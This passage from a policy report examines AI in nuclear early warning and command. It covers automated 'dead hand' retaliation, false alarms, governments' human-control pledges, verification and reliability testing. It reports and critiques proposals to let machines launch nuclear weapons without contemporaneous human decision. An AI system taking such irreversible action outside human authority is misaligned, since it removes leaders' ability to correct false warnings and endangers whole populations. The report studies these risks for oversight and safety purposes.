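Each member of the public read a randomly chosen version, so the differences between the groups are good evidence that the description of automation changed their answers. The result for MPs is less certain, because nine percentage points of 117 MPs is only about ten people.

All the participants also learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A real government would first have to work out whether Russia was bluffing, but the experiments skipped that step. They therefore show how people respond to an automated system they have reason to believe is real, which is probably the most favourable case for the theory.

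A British prime minister deciding whether to fight for Estonia would consult allies and military advisers, perhaps while British soldiers were already dying there. Fear could make the prime minister more willing to back down than an MP answering a survey, while anger or loyalty to an ally could make them less willing. The experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger. They also tested a threat that protects an invasion, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a first strike on the United States. Nobody asked the participants whether automated retaliation would stop them from launching such a strike.

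### False alarms, secrecy and submarines

The most serious objection to automatic launch is that it makes false alarms irreversible. In the earlier invented example, one fusion model processed data from two sensors, and only about half of the joint alarms were real, but officers could still reject the false ones. If every joint alarm launched missiles, about half of the launches would hit a country that had not attacked. O'Brien adds that an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy some of them once it began, so an automated system would have to act on the worst information when it mattered most.

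Any safeguard that lets a person stop a mistaken launch, such as a human override, also lets that person back down from a deliberate threat. An opponent could test whether they would, so the threat would lose some of the force that automation was supposed to give it.

The opponent must also know about the system and believe it is real. Yarynich thought it was, in the words of West Hawaii Today, "utter stupidity" to keep Perimeter secret, because it could deter only an adversary that knew about it. Announcing a system may not be enough to convince an adversary. Schwartz and Horowitz note that no state would share the program's code, in case an enemy found a weakness, and that states will be tempted to bluff if automated threats work. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* considers fully autonomous nuclear weapons unlikely because leaders dislike giving up control,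 and an adversary could dismiss the threat for the same reason. Schwartz and Horowitz argue, however, that the adversary need not be certain, because even a modest chance that the system is real might make it hesitate.

The United States has less need to run these risks because it keeps missile submarines at sea, where an enemy would struggle to find them all. O'Brien suggests giving their captains a letter of last resort, as Britain does, and using mobile command posts and mid-air refuelling to keep the president alive and in contact for longer. A captain with such a letter is given authority in advance, like the officers in Perimeter's bunkers, but no sensor network activates it. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that future AI could make submarines easy to find, which would considerably weaken the case for relying on them.

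### States that could lose everything at once

ChinaTalk also suggests that Russia, unlike the United States, needs an automated nuclear chain of command. The general argument is that a state confident that it can retaliate has little to gain from risky automation, while one that doubts it can may accept the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) argues that the risks countries will take in adding AI to nuclear systems also depend on how the technology progresses and what they believe about that progress. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI warns that AI-enabled assassination by drone might also lead governments to pass launch authority down the ranks or build their own dead-hand systems.

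A state that expects an attack to destroy only its leadership can arrange for surviving officers to take over after a nuclear explosion, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. If it also expects to lose its weapons, it would have to launch them before the enemy's missiles landed, relying on its warning sensors alone. The states most tempted by automatic launch may therefore have the sensors least able to support it, because a country with few weapons in known places may also have few satellites and radars.

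For these states, Schwartz and Horowitz recommend forces that can survive a first strike, which would remove much of the defensive reason for automation. But a state with secure forces might still automate a threat for offensive reasons, such as protecting a conquest. An adversary can also try to reduce the fear that motivates automation. According to Lowther and McGiffin, once the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership.

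## What governments have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that humans will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. Taken at face value, these promises rule out a fully automatic dead hand. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* calls them a "broad but loose consensus" with no agreed definitions or limits. It lists no promise from Israel or North Korea.

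The promises differ mainly in whether they cover informing a decision, making it or executing it. Informing a decision includes everything that shapes what a leader knows, from the first infrared alert to the list of options. Making the decision refers to the leader's own choice. Executing it means turning that choice into a genuine order and carrying it out. Most of the dangers described so far, such as a wrong label that nobody checks or a summary that omits a doubt, arise while officers and software are informing the decision.

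### The American wording

The main US commitment, from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, is to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. General Cotton repeated it in the same March 2025 statement to the Senate that set out his plans for AI. Hays quotes him as adding that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". The commitment is executive policy, so any president can replace it.

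It is the broadest of the American texts, but two of its terms are vague. It does not define "critical", so an official could argue that a filter which discards faint radar echoes is not critical, even though the crew never see what it removes. The other term, "in the loop", comes from weapons policy. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon adopted a definition in 2012 under which a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select the target and authorise the attack. That definition is clear enough for a missile battery, but a warning officer does not select targets or authorise attacks. It is therefore hard to say what being in the loop would require of a warning officer, and pressing a button to forward the machine's warning might be enough.

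*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* is part of the US Congress's yearly act authorising defence spending. Its first half gives the "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal effect, that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and planning if the armed forces take care. The second half sets out a policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and names three: the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

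All three concern either the weapons themselves or what happens once there is an order. The policy is narrower than the 2022 formula because it does not mention the evidence on which a president decides. It has more legal standing, because only Congress can repeal it, but the word "should" creates no duty that a court could easily enforce, and the section requires no reports and sets no penalties. The section does not guarantee that AI will strengthen human decision-making, although *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, claims that it "ensures" this.

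Two months before that act became law, President Biden approved a national security memorandum that, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, prohibited using AI to bypass the existing protocols for launching nuclear weapons. This prohibition also covers the launch procedure but not the warning of an attack, and a later president can withdraw it.

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The directive binds the department's staff, but the department can change it without Congress's approval. Because it governs weapons, it could restrict a missile that selects its own target, but it would not obviously apply to a program that only alerts officers to an attack.

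Congress has since paid more attention to autonomous weapons than to nuclear warning. Of the five AI provisions that the Institute for Law & AI considers especially important in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, one deals with waivers for autonomous weapons and none deals with nuclear command. In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that goes further, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would cover weapon systems that use AI to recommend "targets or courses of action" and would require them to show operators how good and how complete their data were, which is information a nuclear warning officer could also use.

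However, the bill is poorly suited to nuclear command. It makes a "designated commander", who must be a commissioned officer, responsible for each use of force, but only the President, a civilian, can order a nuclear strike. It also applies to weapon systems, so its sponsors would have to specify whether a warning centre's software counts as part of one. The bill has not become law, so it is not binding.

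The narrowest American wording came in February 2026, during a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use the AI company Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". An unnamed senior defence official said US policy was still to have "a human in the loop on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The official added that nobody was considering a policy to give this decision to AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). This wording covers making the decision, but not informing or executing it. The dispute makes that omission more important, because Section 1638 does not prohibit using a language model to inform a nuclear decision, so "all lawful purposes" could include that use.

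Three months after the official's remark, the United States repeated the broader promise. Its report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" in all cases. The report is not legally binding, but as a formal statement to other governments it carries more weight than an unnamed official's reply to a newspaper. The official also claimed to be restating existing policy, so the reply should not be read as dropping the broader promise.

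The 2026 report differs from the 2022 formula in dropping the reference to "all actions critical to" informing the President. This could strengthen the promise, because officials can no longer exempt a step by calling it uncritical, or weaken it, because one human somewhere in the chain might satisfy it. Meanwhile, the work the promise covers is growing. In the Arms Control Association speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. The command also has conventional tasks, so the remark does not establish that AI is used in nuclear warning, but it goes well beyond Cotton's plans of a year earlier.

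### Britain, France, China and Russia

Britain and France made their broadest promise jointly with the United States, in a working paper for the 2022 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. The three governments promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or executing a decision on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper never mentions AI. The promise still applies to AI because it covers every means of informing a decision, but the governments may not have had trained classifiers in mind.

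He also reports that the same sentence appeared in the first draft of an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but that the published version dropped every reference to nuclear weapons. The sentence appeared again in 2024 in the "Blueprint for Action" from an international summit on military AI in South Korea. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint.

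Britain also made a separate promise in its June 2022 defence AI strategy, which guarantees "human political control of our nuclear weapons" however the country uses AI in its strategic systems. The word "political" suggests that elected leaders, not just any human, will decide. The strategy says less than the joint paper about how those leaders would learn what was happening.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that China's official summary made the same point, and that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The statement covers only making the decision. A Chinese white paper a year later added that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that the relevant weapons must stay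 under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. This extends to carrying out a decision, but China has published nothing comparable about informing one. In February 2026 India made a similarly brief promise that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control".

Of these promises, only the one in Russia's report to the 2026 treaty conference mentions judgement. In an unofficial translation, the report says that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest leadership. This wording leaves room for automation to play a role too. It would fit the Perimeter system as most accounts describe it, with duty officers in a bunker making the final decision. Russia has also opposed including terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" in international agreements, arguing that international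 law does not clearly define them. The objection is fair, but it also suits a state that would rather leave the terms undefined.

### The vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. It covers nuclear command, control and communications as a whole, so it is broader than any national promise. In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" of these systems, including those that contain AI. In the second, it urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that explain how they will achieve this and confirm that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The preamble warns of distorted decision-making, shorter response times and misleading outputs.

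The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Although its text includes the word "demands", it is not legally binding. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

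Their reasons varied. Russia thought it too early for the Assembly to take up a subject that the nuclear-armed states had not yet discussed among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the resolution too narrow, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems. None of these reasons is an objection to human control itself, and the resolution's preamble cites the American, Chinese, British and French promises with approval.

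American policy had hardened as well. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) notes that the United States also opposed a general resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. It now said such resolutions risked leading to "a global governance regime" for the technology. The vote on resolution 80/23 is therefore better evidence that these governments do not want other states to set the rules for military AI than that they want machines to decide on nuclear war.

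### The 2026 treaty conference

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its members meet every few years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. In 2026 they failed for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

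*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, in Arms Control Today, cites diplomats who said the conference failed because the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the final document and Iran refused to accept it. AI was not the cause, but the passage on AI had already been removed, so even a successful conference would have produced no new promise. Sethi and Samudra (2026) write that proposals for human control of nuclear command had at first enjoyed "unusually broad support", and InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed this language in earlier drafts. If that report is right, the three Western powers that had voted against the UN resolution were willing to accept some wording on human control six months later, which suggests that a large part of their objection was to how the resolution was worded.

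### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Little followed the 2024 statement until May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to begin a dialogue between their governments on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. They added detail in September. The American account announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese account affirms that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes both accounts, and neither quoted passage mentions nuclear weapons.

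The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [superintelligence] makes". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This covers conventional war and, by implication, nuclear use.

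The understanding is nonetheless weaker than the one of 2024. In Bessent's first sentence, the machine makes the decision and a human is merely "involved". He was speaking on television, so it may be unfair to read his words as closely as a treaty, but there is no better text. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged only that AI remain "under human control". Trump, Xi and President Putin also jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), but that sentence does not address AI.

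### One false warning, nine promises

Suppose a fault in a sensor-fusion model makes both the satellites and the radars appear to show a missile attack on the United States when there is none. The model puts the chance of a real attack at 94%, a figure the Irregular Warfare Center uses in a similar example. The officer on duty has a minute to respond, cannot see the separate sensor reports and has never known the model to be wrong, so the officer confirms the attack. The senior officers pass on the assessment. The President asks how sure they are, is told that an attack is nearly certain, and orders a response. Officers check the President's codes, and the launch crews authenticate the order and carry it out.

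The officer had authority but met none of the other three conditions for critical judgement. The table shows how each text applies to this case. The British and French entries show how those promises would apply if their governments had faced the same events.

| Text | Part of the process it covers | Did the government keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| US formula, 2022 and 2025 | Informing and executing | Probably, because an officer confirmed the warning |
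| Section 1638 | Executing | Yes |
| Pentagon statement, February 2026 | Making | Yes |
| US report to the treaty conference, 2026 | Informing and executing | Probably |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Informing and executing | Only if confirming a warning unseen counts as "control" |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Making, by political leaders | Yes |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Making | Yes |
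| Russian report, 2026 | All three, loosely | Only if the officer's confirmation counts as "judgment" |
| UN resolution 80/23 | All three | Only if the officer's role counts as "oversight" |

No government in this case clearly broke a promise. The narrow promises concern a choice that the President did make. The broad ones depend on terms that nobody has defined, so a lawyer could defend the officer's minute at the console as control, involvement, judgement or oversight.

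The broad wording is still worth having. If the software had instead sent its warning straight to the President's conference, with no officer in between, the United States would have broken the 2022 formula but not Section 1638, the February statement or the agreement with China. If the President had approved a response in advance and a machine had launched it, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed, Section 1638 would apply, because no human would have acted to execute the order. It is less clear that the United States would have broken its agreement with China, because the President could claim to have made the decision months earlier.

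### A first step, or a distraction?

Defenders of the narrow promise can point out that it forbids the worst case, software ordering a nuclear attack by itself, and that ordinary people and foreign governments can understand it. It was also hard to obtain, as China had resisted nuclear talks with the United States for months before it agreed to the single sentence in 2024. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, calls it an important point of convergence between the two countries.

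A broader promise could also be too demanding. Computers have filtered radar echoes since the 1950s, and no crew could approve each deletion. If "human control" of the whole command system meant human approval of every step, every nuclear-armed state would break the promise as soon as it signed. A state might prefer a limited promise that it can keep. Peters, who wants AI to inform commanders but not to decide, would probably be satisfied with the limited promise.

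Critics reply that leaders gave up very little by promising not to hand this decision to a machine, because they were never likely to do so. In the Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, says that keeping a human in the decision-making loop isn't enough, and that the question is how far AI will affect what that human decides. The Irregular Warfare Center similarly objects that the 2024 agreement doesn't cover the minutes before a launch decision. Kimball fears that the speed of AI will weaken human oversight of both plans and decisions.

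The critics are right about where most of the danger lies, and the false warning supports their view. The narrow promise is still worth keeping because it constrains states tempted by automatic retaliation. But governments shouldn't cite it in response to questions about warning or intelligence software, which it doesn't cover. The United States, Britain and France have also promised human involvement in informing a decision, and they could make that promise much more useful by saying what the human must be able to do.

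### Why other states cannot check

Arms control agreements have mostly limited things that the other side can count, such as missiles, bombers and submarines. Limits on software would be harder to verify. Whether a warning program waits for an officer before it forwards an alert might depend on one line in a settings file, which engineers could change within an hour of a foreign inspection. Inspectors would also have to know that the computer they examined was the one in use, and that no second copy of the program ran elsewhere.

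Few states would let inspectors examine their warning software. Revealing it would help an enemy find ways to deceive or disable it, and even a friendly inspector might leak what they saw. Inspectors could also verify little by reading the code if it contained a trained model. To check a promise that covers informing decisions, they would need access to intelligence programs too, since a mistake there can reach the President just as one in a warning centre can.

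Critical judgement depends on officers' time, training and freedom to disagree as much as on the code, and two countries with identical programs could differ greatly in all three. Even with better inspection, a foreign inspector could not tell from a computer whether a lieutenant would dare to contradict it. A government can test such things in its own forces, but other governments would have to take its word for the results.

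Governments could sign the same statement in good faith and still understand their obligations differently. Su and colleagues report that in China, nuclear command, control and communications refers mainly to the software and applications of the technical command systems, while the American definition is much wider. Each country also has its own idea of human control. Some may mean that a person must approve an action, and others that a person can intervene to stop one.

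### What could still build confidence

War on the Rocks suggests judging the US-China arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. These measures do not require inspectors, but they work only to the extent that each side believes the other.

The easiest step would be for governments to declare more exactly how they keep human control. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. Resolution 80/23 asks nuclear-armed states to publish how they keep control, without harming their national security. A government could usefully declare, for example, that no warning will reach the head of government until officers have compared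 the separate sensor reports, and that a combined score never counts as confirmation. This would reveal no code. Outsiders could not prove that officers obeyed the declaration, but the officers' superiors could hold them to it, and a later government that wanted to weaken it would have to do so publicly or lie about it.

According to The Straits Times, Jiang and the Brookings Institution's Melanie Sisson, who take part in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries, also propose limits on attacking each other's command systems. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems, and Jiang would forbid AI from attacking them autonomously. Neither government has endorsed the proposals. These limits would be as hard to verify as any other limit on software, and a victim might not be able to tell a forbidden attack from a malfunction. But both sides have a strong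 interest in keeping the other's warning system working, since an opponent who suddenly loses it may assume a nuclear attack is under way.

Governments could exchange some information without exposing their current systems. They might compare old false alarms, including how long it took to find the cause, or describe the kinds of test a warning program has to pass. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems they find most destabilising and discuss them in existing meetings on military AI and nuclear disarmament. A state could learn from such exchanges that a rival took the problem seriously, though a clever rival could fake its concern.

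The incident channel agreed in September could be the most practical of these measures. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out that each government would first need a way to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Governments would also have to overcome their reluctance to admit a warning-system fault that an enemy could exploit.

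They would also need to decide who receives the message, or it might not reach the right people, as happened with Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch. A call between presidents about a malfunctioning program would do little good if the officers reading the program's output did not learn of the malfunction in time.

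## How AI components can be tested, limited and reviewed

Foreign inspectors can hardly verify how a state uses AI in nuclear command, but the state can test its own software before relying on it. Engineers who build safety systems for nuclear power stations similarly have to justify trusting equipment that may never be used in the emergency it was built for. Their methods also suit nuclear warning, although they show that a good test record proves little about how a system would handle an event as rare as a nuclear attack.

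### From specification to removal

The work starts with a written specification of what the component does, in which conditions, and how often it may fail. "Improve missile warning" is too vague to test. A testable specification might require a classifier to label hot spots seen by one type of satellite, cap the share of launches it may miss, and state that its label never counts as confirmation by a second sensor. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, wants the Pentagon to accredit each model for a specific use and not as generally safe for government. Accreditation by use matters most for language models, because the same program could summarise both maintenance logs and intelligence reports.

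Engineers then list the ways the component could fail. For older equipment, they aimed to finish this list before the system entered service. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that this is infeasible for AI, because developers discover new risks only in tests that resemble real use. The evidence for an AI component therefore has to be recent and reproducible, and cover as much of the component's work as possible.

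Engineers should test the component first alone, then connected to the equipment around it, then with the crews who will use it. They can also run it beside the existing system on live data, without anyone acting on its output. Once it is in service, staff should compare its labels with what the events turned out to be and watch for inputs unlike those in the tests. The specification should set out in advance who can remove the component and on what evidence, because officers who have come to depend on it will probably want to keep it.

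*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) works through a hypothetical purchase of targeting software. It finds that the Pentagon's general instructions already require a test strategy, but that the measures specific to AI come from supplementary guidance by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. AI agents are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) quotes the department's promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" and points out that such promises need evidence. That evidence is harder to get for an agent than for a classifier because an agent's early mistake changes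 the situation it faces at every later step. Engineers therefore have to test whole sequences of steps.

### Three million tests

If a component fails in a fraction x of cases and the tests are independent, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − x)ⁿ, the formula that Salako and Zhao (2022) use in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below x, engineers need enough tests that a component failing at that rate would have had only a 5% chance of passing them all:

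(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small x gives x ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a component passes n tests without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, they can therefore say only that the component fails less than once in 100 cases. A limit of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If the component fails once, they need about 4.7 million tests in total to support the one-in-a-million limit.

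*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that mechanical and electrical engineers often use zero-failure testing with only a few runs, because each run is expensive. Simulated software tests cost little, and at one per second, three million would take 35 days. Collecting that many real events would take far longer. NORAD held 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, and at that rate three million would take about 1,200 years.

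The limit also needs a unit, because a contractor could truthfully describe very different error rates as "one in a million". A classifier that examines 1,000 hot spots a day gives a false alarm about every three years if it mistakes one hot spot in a million for a missile, but about every 2,700 years if it makes that mistake on one day in a million.

Engineers can use peacetime data to estimate an upper limit on a classifier's false alarm rate. At 1,000 hot spots a day, the classifier would process three million in a little over eight years, and it could run alongside the existing system without issuing alerts. But these data are of little use for estimating how often it would miss real missiles. For that, engineers have only test launches, other countries' launches and simulations.

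The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao explain that software failures often cluster, because one difficult situation produces many difficult inputs in a row. If engineers produce three million tests by slightly varying 300 simulated attacks, the results may provide little more evidence than 300 tests, which would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 100.

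Salako and Zhao find that, in some situations, a perfect record deserves less confidence than a record with some failures. This is likely because a perfect record could mean that all the tests came from the same run of easy cases, whereas an isolated failure between successes suggests that failures do not cluster. Salako and Zhao also warn that testing is futile unless the assessor already has good reason to trust the system, because otherwise even favourable results will eventually lower the assessor's confidence. Reading the code can provide part of that initial trust for ordinary software, but not for a trained model.

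### What a simulated attack can prove

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three requirements for testing. There must be a large number of tests, the test cases must represent those the system will meet in use, and passing must show a general ability, not just that the system has learned to pass. The last two requirements are hard to meet with simulated nuclear attacks.

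A simulator contains only what its programmers thought of. The designers of the Thule radar did not think of the moon. If they had also written a simulator, a classifier could have passed three million tests on it and still failed at the first moonrise. Simulating a mass attack also requires guessing the enemy's tactics, the jamming and the effect of the first explosions on the sensors. An enemy who learned of these guesses could plan around them. If engineers train and test a model on the same simulator, the model may learn quirks of the simulated missiles that real ones lack.

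Statistical methods can partly address the limits of testing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) observes that existing test cases often do not match the operating environment, and proposes modelling how likely each kind of situation is so that engineers can choose tests in the right proportions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance of meeting a failure that has not appeared in testing. Engineers update the limit as they run more tests, and can stop when it falls below their threshold. The method can also correct for differences between testing and use if the engineers know what those differences are.

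These methods could work well for a satellite classifier in peacetime, because engineers can count how often fires, reflections and rocket launches occur. They have no such counts for the different kinds of nuclear attack, so in a test report they could justify a limit only for the kinds they had simulated.

A good test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Retraining can change numbers throughout a model, so an update that stops it from mistaking sunlight for missiles may also make it miss some real ones. Strictly, the count of tests starts again from zero after each update. Engineers can reuse earlier results if they have evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, such as results from repeating all the old tests and running both versions on the same live data. They face the same problem if the model stays unchanged but a new satellite sends it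 sharper images.

A cautious operator would freeze the model while it is in service and keep the previous version ready. Freezing it has little downside in missile warning, because rockets change slowly, but more in cyber defence, where a model a few months old may not detect the latest attack.

### Sorting uses by risk

Nobody could gather this much evidence for every program, so officials have to decide which uses need the most. Hays offers three illustrative levels of risk.

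| Risk | What a failure could cause | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | Catastrophic or irreversible consequences | Carrying out a strike without human authorisation; launch-on-warning decisions driven by opaque models; crisis advice that people treat as authoritative |
| Medium | Worse decisions, more errors or instability | Help with targeting; automated message routing; ranking information for command centres |
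| Low | Limited direct consequences | Predictive maintenance; monitoring sensors and links; training simulators |

Automated message routing is hard to classify because the seemingly routine task of picking the fastest available link could affect who makes decisions. Hays warns that rerouting could leave out important decision-makers and create a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority, in which others decide because the right people are no longer connected.

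During a missile warning, the software might flag the line to a radar site as possibly compromised and disconnect it. The conference would continue, and every message that reached it would be genuine, but the radar crew, who see no missiles on their screens, could not tell anyone. If the President then ordered a launch, a program classed as medium-risk would have contributed to the catastrophe used to define the high-risk group.

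Some of the low-risk examples are doubtful too. The false attack of November 1979 was a simulation that reached the live display, so a training simulator is low-risk only if it has no connection to the warning system. Software that monitors sensors could lead an officer to disbelieve a working radar. Hays's table rates crisis advice as high-risk when people treat it as authoritative under time pressure, so its risk level can change even if the program doesn't. Software that is fairly harmless in a planning exercise might therefore be very dangerous during an alert.

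It therefore makes more sense to classify each use of a program than the program as a whole. For each use, a reviewer could ask what would happen if the program failed without anyone noticing, who would lose evidence or contact, and whether that person would have another way to get it. A fixed telephone line that the routing software could not control would make the failure in the radar example much less dangerous.

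### Testing components and reviewing the whole system

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo proposes a standard risk assessment for AI in the nuclear enterprise. Testers would measure how often a model confidently produces false content, using data similar to what it would process in service. They would observe whether operators rely on the model too much when tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also stage attacks on the system to see how the model and its operators respond.

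Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and two Pentagon policy offices would write the assessment. Strategic Command would then carry it out with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The memo also recommends that this office and DARPA join the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials that oversees the arsenal, because the council has no member focused on AI.

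Testing tired operators would be especially valuable because the experiments on AI advice mostly involved students or members of the public with little at stake. But the memo sets no pass marks, and Strategic Command would help write and run the tests of software it wants to use.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's September 2026 article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how accidents, mistakes or unauthorised acts could lead to nuclear use. The article's author, Isabelle Williams, argues that AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that engineers can test them adequately. She also wants governments to understand better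 where they are using AI, including in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

The two proposals would find different faults. Testers examining a single component might discover that a classifier mistakes sunlight for missiles. In a fail-safe review, officials might learn that two approved classifiers were trained on the same flawed data, or that much of a warning briefing comes from an intelligence program nobody considered nuclear. But a review held every few years would miss a bad update installed a month after it ended, so a government would need both. Using independent testers would make the Federation's assessment more credible.

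The United States has completed two fail-safe reviews. An advisory committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick finished the first in 1992, and *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits it with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the Pentagon acted on the committee's work on coded control devices and finished adding them to ballistic missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. Most of the findings are still secret, and little is public about what happened to the advice on the rest of the command system.

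Congress ordered the second review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Its scope included nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems for warning and attack assessment, according to the Pentagon description quoted in NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*. The review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, but that paper gives no findings, so it is unclear whether the reviewers examined any trained models. There is good reason for another review, however thorough this one was, because it ended before General Cotton set out his plans for AI in March 2025 and well before his successor called AI integral to the command's mission.

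Other states could hold reviews without negotiating a treaty or admitting inspectors. NTI and its partners have held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a collection of documents from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, lists a 2026 joint statement of support from four organisations, including the Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank.

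### Design measures that help people judge

With tests and reviews, fewer machine errors reach a crew. Designers can make the remaining errors easier for the crew to catch. The costs below are rough estimates, because no warning centre has published measurements.

| Measure | Condition for judgement it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data beside the AI's label | Independent evidence | Seconds of reading for each event; more capacity on satellite links |
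| Separate channel without AI | Independent evidence | Extra equipment and staff; perhaps a minute for a call |
| Displayed uncertainty | Competence | Seconds of reading; training to interpret it |
| Human assessment recorded before the AI's | Independent evidence and time to use it | About a minute for each event |
| Drills with wrong AI output | Competence | Crew hours; a separate training system |
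| Audit logs | Competence, through later learning | Storage, analysts' time and protection from spies |
| Tested manual operation | Authority to reject the AI in practice | Training in two methods; slower assessments |

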